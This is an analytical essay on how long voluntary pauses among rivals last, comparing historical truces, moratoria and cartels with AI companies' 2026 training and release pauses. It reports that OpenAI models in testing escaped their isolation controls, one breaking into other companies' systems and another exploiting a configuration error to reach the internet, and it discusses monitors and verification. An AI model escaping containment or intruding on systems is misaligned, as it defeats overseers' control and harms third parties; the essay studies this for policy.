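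Axelrod's payoffs show how large that difference can be. Suppose a player must choose between always defecting and holding back until the other defects, and thinks there is a probability p that the other has chosen to hold back. If the other has, holding back gains the player (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) over the whole game. If not, it costs the player 1 in the first round. Holding back is therefore the better bet when

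p × (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p.

| Discount factor δ | How likely the other must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

At a discount factor of 0.5, a pause is possible in theory, but only if each player is certain that the other will cooperate. At 0.9, a player can risk starting one even with little reason to trust the other. So mistrust, the difficulty in a stag hunt, can also stop a pause from starting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

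These results show that patience and payoffs cause restraint, because the experimenter changes the payoffs. Studies of real cartels and wars can only suggest this. But the players in the experiments are mostly students playing for small sums. They usually see each other's moves at once, and nobody orders them to defect. For these reasons, the experiments are weak evidence of how long a government or a company would wait.

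### The historical cases side by side

In the table, the cost of waiting is what the rivals gave up while everyone kept the pause. The prize is what one of them could have gained by breaking it first. Both are rough judgements.

| Pause | Rivals | Breaches visible? | Cost of waiting | Prize for moving first | Stated end | Outside pressure | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
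| Christmas truce, 1914 | Many small units | Yes | Low | Small | None | Commanders against | Days, in places weeks | Orders |
| Live and let live, 1914–18 | Two battalions per sector | To the enemy, less to headquarters | Low | Small for most men | None | Commanders against | Varied by sector | Raids ordered by headquarters |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research field | Mostly on publication | Low | A few months' lead | A planned conference | Funders for | 7 months | Safety rules |
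| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | 39 scientists at first | Mostly on publication | Moderate | A research lead | 60 days, then extended | Governments for | 1 year | Signers called it off |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Any capable clinic | Sometimes only after a birth | Low for most | Fame | None | Scientists and some laws for | Under 3 years to first known breach | Broken, but most still comply |
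| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Nobody able yet | Probably, by funders | Low | Doubtful | None | Scientists for | 2 years so far | Continues, untested |
| Donut Hole pollock, 1993–95 | 6 states | Mostly | Very low | Small | 2 years | Coastal states for | 3 years | Treaty |
| Central Arctic fishing, 2015–21 | 5 states at first | Mostly | None yet | None yet | None | Little | 6 years | Treaty |
| Indian Ocean seabed, from 2006 | 4 companies | Mostly | Low | Small | None | Threat of a trawling ban | 12 years to first binding closures | Binding rules, in stages |
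| Krill zones, from 2018 | 5 companies, now 8 | In yearly reviews | Low | Moderate | Each March, then renewed | Conservationists for | 8 years so far | Continues |
| Spirits advertising, 1936–96 | Main US distillers | Within hours | Low, later high | Small, later large | None | Congress for, less so by 1996 | 60 years | Seagram defected |
| Amazon soy, 2006–26 | Traders with 90% of purchases | Yes | Low until 2026 | Small until 2026 | Short terms, none after 2016 | Customers for, farm states against | 19 years | State withdrew tax breaks |
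| Police face recognition, from 2020 | 3 companies | Partly | Low | Small | One year or a new law | Campaigners for | 6 years so far | Continues, scope unclear |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | 3 states | In the open air, less so underground | High | Moderate | 1 year, later none | World opinion for | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | 2 states, one taking part | Yes | High | Moderate | Renewed several times | World opinion for | 19 months | Soviet Union gave up |
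| Short-range nuclear withdrawals, from 1991 | 2 states | Poorly | Low | Small | None | Soviet collapse for | Disputed | Russian compliance disputed |
| Nuclear tests, from the 1990s | 5 states at first | All but very small ones | Low for those with most data | Moderate | Some fixed, later none | Unratified treaty for | About 30 years so far | Continues among the five |
| New START limits, from 2026 | 2 states | Missiles yes, warheads no | Rising | Moderate | None agreed | China's build-up against | 10 months so far | Continues informally |

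Eighteen cases are too few to separate the causes statistically. The first six features alone could combine in 64 ways, even if each could only be present or absent. Possible causes also occur together. The recombinant DNA pause, for example, was short, required little sacrifice, had the main funder's backing and led up to a planned conference, and any one of these might have been enough for it to hold. Five of the cases involve Washington and Moscow, so they are hardly independent.

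Famous cases are over-represented too. In the nineteen industries that scholars had chosen for case studies, cartels lasted 14 years on average, compared with 3.7 to 10 years in broader samples. A few long-lived cartels raised that average, since the median was only six years, much like in the other samples. Levenstein and Suslow add that failed cartels leave fewer records. The same is probably true of a truce that lasted one morning, or a moratorium that scientists discussed but never announced.

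The end of a pause can also be hard to date. Members of one chemical cartel later disagreed about whether it had ended in 1992 or only gone through a difficult period. The best evidence in the table therefore comes from pauses in which one condition changed while most of the others stayed the same.

### The conditions, in order of support

The best-supported explanation is that pauses last when waiting costs their members little. This was true of most of the pauses that lasted more than ten years. The Indian Ocean companies mostly closed seabed too deep to trawl, and the soy traders could buy from land that farmers had already cleared. Stronger evidence is that pauses ended when their cost rose. The distillers kept their advertisements off the air for sixty years but gave up after losing sales to beer. The soy traders left in the month that staying began to cost them tax breaks, although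 their monitoring still worked as well as ever. The cartels with a nearly bankrupt member and the laboratory results fit the same pattern.

Having little to lose by waiting is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a pause to last. The soldiers in the Christmas truce lost almost nothing by it, but it was over in most places within days. The test halt of 1958 lasted almost three years, although American generals and weapons scientists wanted to resume testing. Having little to lose is also the least surprising explanation for why a pause lasts, and a pause in which members give up nothing may not be restraining them much.

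Rivals also need whoever can give them orders to accept the pause, or at least not to know about it. Generals ended the trench truces, a state legislature ended the soy moratorium, and the authorities ended most of the convicted cartels. Yet live-and-let-live truces survived in many sectors against the wishes of every high command, and the cartels lasted eight years on average despite being illegal, because the people in charge didn't know enough to intervene. Secrecy can also make a pause less stable, since cartels that used trade associations were less likely to fall apart by themselves but more likely to be caught. Rivals who announce their pause lose the protection of secrecy.

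The third factor is an expected successor, such as a treaty or a set of safety rules. The biologists, the Donut Hole states and the Arctic states all had one or soon began negotiating one. The definitive ceasefires also support this. Fortna's finding that states work hardest on the most difficult cases is evidence against the idea that governments draft rules only for pauses they already want to keep. The distillers are the obvious counterexample, since they held back for sixty years with no successor expected. The nuclear powers have also waited about thirty years for a treaty that is not in force. For most of that time both groups had little to gain by resuming, so a successor probably matters more when the parties have more to gain.

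There is moderate evidence that tolerating small breaches helps a pause last. Eisenhower held off testing after the Soviet explosions of November 1958, and the pause continued for almost three more years. Other distillers did not follow when Publicker began broadcast advertising in 1961, and the United States did not respond to India's 1998 tests with its own. The limited cartel figures also support tolerance. But soldiers in the trenches often retaliated two or three times over and still kept their truces, so harsh retaliation need not end a pause if the offender accepts it.

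The evidence for monitoring is more mixed than theory suggests. Monitoring seems to help ceasefires, at least compared with a bare promise. But the soy traders had perhaps the best monitoring of any case in the table, and they left anyway. Seagram's commercials and the Soviet tests of 1961 also broke pauses, even though rivals were sure to notice them. And Washington and Moscow withdrew short-range weapons in 1991 without inspections, though they still dispute the result. Monitoring reassures rivals who would rather hold back if the others do, as in a stag hunt, but it does much less to keep in a rival that has decided to leave, unless the others can stop it in time.

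Of the possible explanations, the evidence is weakest for the idea that pauses last longer among fewer rivals, even though theory favours it and ceasefires fail faster with more warring parties. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing collapsed with only three members, while the recombinant DNA pause held across laboratories in several countries. One convicted cartel had 35 members. Many of the larger cartels relied on a trade association, so good organisation may make up for the difficulty of having many members.

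### Four ways a pause ends

Eleven of the eighteen pauses have ended or given way to something else. Binding rules replaced four of them: the recombinant DNA pause, the Donut Hole, the central Arctic and the Indian Ocean closures. Replacement can take years and leave gaps, as it did in the Indian Ocean.

Higher authorities ended three of the pauses: the two wartime truces and the soy moratorium. An authority can do this without forbidding restraint. The British generals demanded raids, and Mato Grosso only took away a tax benefit. A pause can fail in this way even if every member has kept to it and wants to continue.

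The distillers' ban and the 1958 test halt each ended when a member defected after preparing in private. In both cases, the other members joined the defector rather than punishing it. After He Jiankui's breach, by contrast, most other scientists kept to the pause.

No outside entrant ended any of the eighteen pauses, though entry was the most common cause of breakdown in the cartel case studies. In the vitamin B6 cartel, for example, Chinese producers went from 3 per cent of the world market in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. The members decided to end the cartel in 1994 because by holding back they were only giving away customers. An outsider can also make a pause largely pointless without ending it, as Clearview did by selling face recognition to the police.

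The other two endings fit none of the four. The flu researchers ended their own moratorium, and Gorbachev gave up a halt the United States had never joined.

### Buying time, or removing the pressure

Rivals often pause because competition has begun to harm them. *Costs and Cover*, a study of ceasefires in civil wars, finds that ceasefires are more likely to begin when violence is intense and when leaders have political cover, such as a mediator's involvement. The pause then reduces the harm, which removes some of the reason to reach a lasting agreement.

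*Ceasefires* (Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025) describes how a ceasefire can help or hinder a settlement. It can make a settlement easier to trust by showing that each side means what it says and can control its own forces. But it can also make the conflict bearable, which leaves the side that benefits from the status quo with little reason to compromise, and either side may use the time to rearm. In about a third of separatist conflicts since 1989, long ceasefires have contained the violence without settling the dispute. Colombia's government and the FARC rebels negotiated while the fighting continued and formally agreed to stop only after they had settled the main issues. In the Philippines, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group, stopped fighting early and also reached an agreement, but the talks were long.

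Much depends on whether the people who can write the rules are themselves held back by the pause. The molecular biologists wanted to resume their experiments and could do so only by agreeing on precautions, so they settled the outline in a few days at Asilomar. The distillers, by contrast, benefited from waiting. Their ban removed the commercials that Congress might otherwise have outlawed, and no law followed. The partial test ban of 1963 probably reduced the pressure for a full ban in a similar way, on a larger scale, because it ended most of the fallout while allowing tests to continue.

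It helps a pause last if the parties give up little by waiting, but this also makes a binding rule less urgent. The Arctic states still agreed on a treaty because it required them to give up as little as the pause did, and the Donut Hole states did so because they had almost no fish left to argue about. Rivals with more at stake need some other reason to finish the rules, such as a conference date or a funder that will not pay until the rules exist.

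A pause meant to last until rules are written may still fail if the people pausing are not the ones writing the rules. The flu researchers stopped their experiments during their moratorium, but the governments drafting the rules had no experiments of their own on hold. The researchers ended the moratorium before the American rules were ready.

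## What have AI companies paused so far, and how much did it slow them?

The flu researchers paused a whole line of experiments, but AI companies that pause usually stop only one stage of their work, so how much they slow down depends on which stage they stop.

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable yet built. Companies build one in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns by predicting what comes next in a large amount of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and the training makes behaviour that scores well more likely. The company then tests the model and lets its staff use it, often to help build the next one, before releasing it to customers. A company can be at every stage at once, with one model in pretraining, another in RL and a third on sale.

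Delaying pretraining postpones the next generation of models, but the company can still improve the ones it has. Pausing reinforcement learning stops the newest model from getting better, and limiting internal use means researchers can't rely on it as much in their work. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse and costs the company sales, but it hardly slows research because staff can still use the model.

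Companies also delay models or limit access to them for reasons other than restraint. In 2025 Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model, reportedly because engineers could not improve it enough, and xAI released Grok 3 about two months later than Elon Musk had promised. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because it lacked computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Governments have also asked companies to hold models back. None of these is a spontaneous pause. A company gains little by releasing a model that doesn't work, and a company that obeys a government is not acting of its own accord.

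### Promises to stop

Anthropic paused before it had any product on sale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude reached the public in March 2023.

That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter eventually signed by more than 30,000 people. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies would not agree.

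No leading company agreed to stop. Google said in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, announced xAI in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but this was not a pause because OpenAI had no plans to start training it yet.

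Later in 2023 Anthropic made a firmer promise in its safety policy, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. In June it called instead for a mechanism that would let companies slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

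Then in July, more than 1,000 employees of AI developers put pressure on their own companies by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. The companies came to use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the development of frontier models without stopping it.

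The statement did not by itself stop any work. Like the biologists' letter of 1974, it came from people who did the work it addressed. But Berg and the other biologists could postpone their own experiments, while an engineer at OpenAI cannot cancel a training run.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after models in testing or training got past the controls meant to isolate them. In one case, models also broke into other companies' systems.

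OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the first halt. Right after the July break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly under new controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published the statement, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules.

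Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It announced no halt to pretraining. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described this as a pause in "frontier training efforts", a broader pause than the company announced.

The new rules may slow OpenAI for longer than the two weeks did. The company now runs automated monitors over its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the models need. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no overall figure.

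Outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of all this, although the company said it planned to involve external organisations later. No rival seems to have stopped anything in response.

In September the heads of the leading companies began talking publicly about slowing down together. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The next day Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and asked democratic governments and the industry to set the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on AI technology.

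Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Parekh's *AI* (2026) says Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. Altman said putting safety first would have drawbacks but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

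The companies had agreed on a direction, but none of them stopped any work that day. The only immediate commitment was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Whereas the cigarette makers had asked Congress for an antitrust exemption in 1969, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, or for a law, before acting on safety.

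Later that autumn the US government produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, on embedded evaluators, the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". By that description, it recommends evaluators but does not require companies to admit them. Evaluators can monitor a pause, but a company can admit them without pausing anything.

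OpenAI's second halt began on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay, and lasted 11 days. A new incident prompted it, not an agreement between the companies. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the halt on 27 September.

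On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed RL and the internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. If both activities stopped for the whole 11 days, researchers lost the help of their best models as well as the chance to improve them. This pause probably slowed its developer more per day than any other AI pause so far. The evidence for it, too, came largely from OpenAI itself, since Altman's promise to admit evaluators was only about a week old when the pause began. Again, no rival seems to have matched it.

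### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions, each on a different stage of the work, and some news reports merged them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the restrictions and makes clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining.

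| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next generation, planned for November | Other research and development | January at the earliest |
| Release hold | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | When the filters against misuse are good enough |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use and testing | No date given |
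| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | Safety and security work with the new model, and all research with older ones | 14 days after training |

The waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei called it an experiment and said it might grow longer. Constantin notes that the waiting period came a few weeks after Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has not adopted a wait that long on its own.

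Anthropic delayed pretraining to gain time to protect the next model's weights, the numbers that store what a trained model has learned, and to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. The company may extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic is also moving staff from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. These transfers could slow Anthropic more than the release delay, because they are indefinite and the delay may end in January.

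Anthropic's restrictions are easier to check than OpenAI's earlier halts were. According to Johnson, evaluators from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now work inside the company with access like that of employees. A pretraining run uses a great many computer chips, so they would have a fair chance of noticing one that started early.

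It is much harder to show that the run would otherwise have begun in November. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its time and computing power on the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public deception. That is plausible if Anthropic lied about the delay, but less so if managers chose a date that barely disrupted their plans.

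The waiting period may be harder to enforce, because someone has to judge what research a model is being used for. Safety research is exempt, but work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful.

The same day, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they also proposed shared safety standards, but no matching delay has followed. Constantin reports that a day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow.

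The companies have paused at different times. OpenAI had already resumed RL when Anthropic put off pretraining. Each set its own terms and did not make its pause depend on the other's. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did the same when they limited face recognition in 2020. Altman has said that the whole field needs shared standards but that OpenAI will act on its own in the meantime.

### Why six weeks may amount to three days

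The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. Staff can look for better training methods and improve existing models, and the computers set aside for pretraining can do other work. The next run starts six weeks late but benefits from six more weeks of research, which makes up for most of the lost time.

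A waiting period would achieve more if a company kept to it for every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence. The table shows their results beside the project's own.

| Wait after each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay before superintelligence |
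|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland describes his figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain medians. They also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day commitment is weaker, since it covers only models that advance the frontier and the company may drop the experiment.

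Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If a new model would let them work 20 per cent faster, then in a 14-day wait they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days. These figures are invented, but they show why a wait matters more when each model is a large advance on the last. The losses also add up from one model to the next, which is why the delays in the table grow for the later milestones.

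The mathematician Olle Häggström estimated a total delay of 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure of 37. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed six more generations of Claude with a 14-day wait after each, and that all progress stops during each wait. He meant this as an optimistic estimate and still thought it hopelessly inadequate.

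In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China.

But this argument is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate. If continuing research makes up for nearly all of the six weeks, Anthropic also loses only a few days of its lead. If the delay halves its lead, it must slow the company's progress by much more than three days. A pause that leaves most research running does little harm to the company for the same reason that it does little to slow AI. Investors did not seem worried by the pause. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the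 market opened after the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

Amodei has better arguments for the delay than its length. Anthropic wants to finish certain protections before the next model exists, and the delay gives it a full six extra weeks to do so, however quickly its other research moves. It also hopes to set an example. Amodei believes responsible practices spread because job applicants and customers come to expect them from every company. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, agrees that a 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one.

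In his September essay, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of these measures comes close to that. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait is about a third of a year.

The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because this would slow research that all these pauses allow to continue. Amodei is open to such limits, according to Johnson, but would rather block the training and use of new models until their safeguards catch up. He argues that this would give companies a reason to build the safeguards. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably when a model's safeguards are good enough.

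## Do AI pauses meet the conditions that made other pauses last?

Most pauses that lasted required their members to give up little, and so did the AI pauses of 2026. Anthropic delayed one training run for six weeks while most of its research continued. Campaigners and some researchers want every leading company, in China as well as the United States, to stop developing more capable models for months or years. Companies would have to give up more under such a halt, anyone who broke it would gain more, and it would be harder to check.

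### What waiting costs and what going first could win

A company that stopped training new models could still use its computers to serve customers or do safety research, much as the soy traders kept buying from land that farmers had already cleared. If everyone waited, the main drawback would be delay. Companies would earn less from new products, and patients would wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find. Amodei counts such benefits among the reasons not to stop.

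Pausing alone is much riskier than pausing together. If Amodei's estimates of how far ahead the leaders are prove right, a company that paused alone for three months could fall behind its American rivals, and a country that did so for a year could lose its lead.

The prize for going first is harder to estimate. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow quickly, and a government that turned that lead into a military advantage could be safe from retaliation. The people with the most influence over the decision seem to think the prize is large. According to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump has resisted calls to slow down, saying that slowing down would help China catch up. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

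None of the long-lasting pauses had to survive the temptation of a prize that large. But a distiller who advertised while the others held back risked little more than a hearing in Congress, whereas a company that rushed to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work) might lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else.

### When holding back serves a state's own interest

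In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue from that shared danger that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The harm from loss of control is C, which can be more than 1 because extinction would be worse than coming second.

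A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1.

Here r is the 15 per cent risk, q is the chance that the rival would win if both paused, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival is racing instead, the condition becomes

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1.

This is usually a much higher bar, because a state that holds back alone will probably lose. For two equally capable states (q = 0.5), the formulas give these thresholds:

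| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, r = 0.15, σ = 0.1 | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Less danger from racing, r = 0.05 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Under the first row's assumptions, both states race if the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. If the harm would be more than 8.9 times the benefit, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those two values, they are in a stag hunt, and whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other.

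When one state is ahead, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses even against a racing rival once losing control would be about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The follower keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance it would not otherwise have.

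These results depend heavily on what counts as a pause. When both states in the model pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence safely, and neither loses anything by the delay. That is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, and it leaves out the losses from waiting, which were the biggest influence on how long real pauses lasted. The 15 per cent figure also sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a racing state gains. Each state moves only once, so the model cannot show whether either would cheat later.

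In practice, what matters is governments' estimate of C. Roussel and colleagues think this estimate is rising, and cite the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. They accept that public concern does not always change policy. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

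### What outsiders can see

A release is public, so everyone would notice if a company broke a pause on releases. Pretraining is harder to detect. It needs a large data centre, which satellites can find, but their images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Internal research is the hardest to detect, because a company can run many small experiments, and an outsider would need to know what its staff were using their models for.

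Evaluators working inside a company can see much of this, and Anthropic has let some in. But they can reassure other companies only about the one they work inside, and no such arrangement covers Chinese developers.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would go much further. Both countries would declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, all training would take place in audited clusters, and research would be open to view. No rival powers have tried this. The plan could also fail because the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can expose secrets and so make it less safe, a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control.

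Even good monitoring may not make an AI pause last, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961. Monitoring would have to detect a breach early enough for the other side to respond.

### How growing computing power shortens the response time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a follower would take to catch a leader that had stopped. In the paper's example, two countries freeze the abilities of their best AI but continue safety research, and one is six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from methods that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. Copying helps less as the gap narrows, so catching up would take 12 months, twice the original lead.

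Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more computing power and catches up faster, even though the gap in abilities hasn't changed.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking the pause is worth 3.2 if the rival does not respond in time, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that waits while the other breaks the pause gets 0.6, so once it discovers the breach it restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0. If inspectors find breaches at an average rate of m per month, and the rival has w months in which to respond, the chance that they miss a breach is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as

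1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, that is, when m ≥ 0.383/w.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will monitor at a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits are equal when the response time is 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Would both countries pay for it? |
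|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The response time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that voluntary cooperation is no longer stable. Both countries might race even before then, because mutual racing is stable throughout. Monitoring just good enough to deter cheating would fail to detect 68 per cent of breaches until it was too late.

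Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
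| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot begin |
| Leader would win 60 per cent of the control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Two assumptions matter more than any of these. The first is that computing power keeps growing. If an agreement also limited chips so that the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the response time would stop shrinking. The second is that overtaking the paused leader is a victory in itself. In Gan's scenario, a follower that breaks the pause on its first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts with the computing power it has built up and is still the first, at month 39.6, to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The response time therefore matters only if a country could use a temporary lead decisively, for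 example against its rival.

The threat to restart can also fail. If a race is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project's scenario implies, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, and the rival would know it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough for the threat to work, but cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

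### Who could break a pause

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all build frontier models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the Chinese companies close behind. Many cartels with at least as many members lasted for years, and the number of rivals has been a poor guide to how long pauses last. The gap between the leaders and the rest probably matters more, because it determines how soon a company outside the pause could take the leaders' customers.

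Some of the Chinese companies also publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it and train it further, and nobody can recall it. Building a new frontier model still takes many chips, so a small group with a downloaded model could not overtake the leaders by itself. But if the leaders stopped, customers would have less reason to pay for their models as the free ones caught up. The vitamin B6 cartel had the same problem when its members lost their market to Chinese producers.

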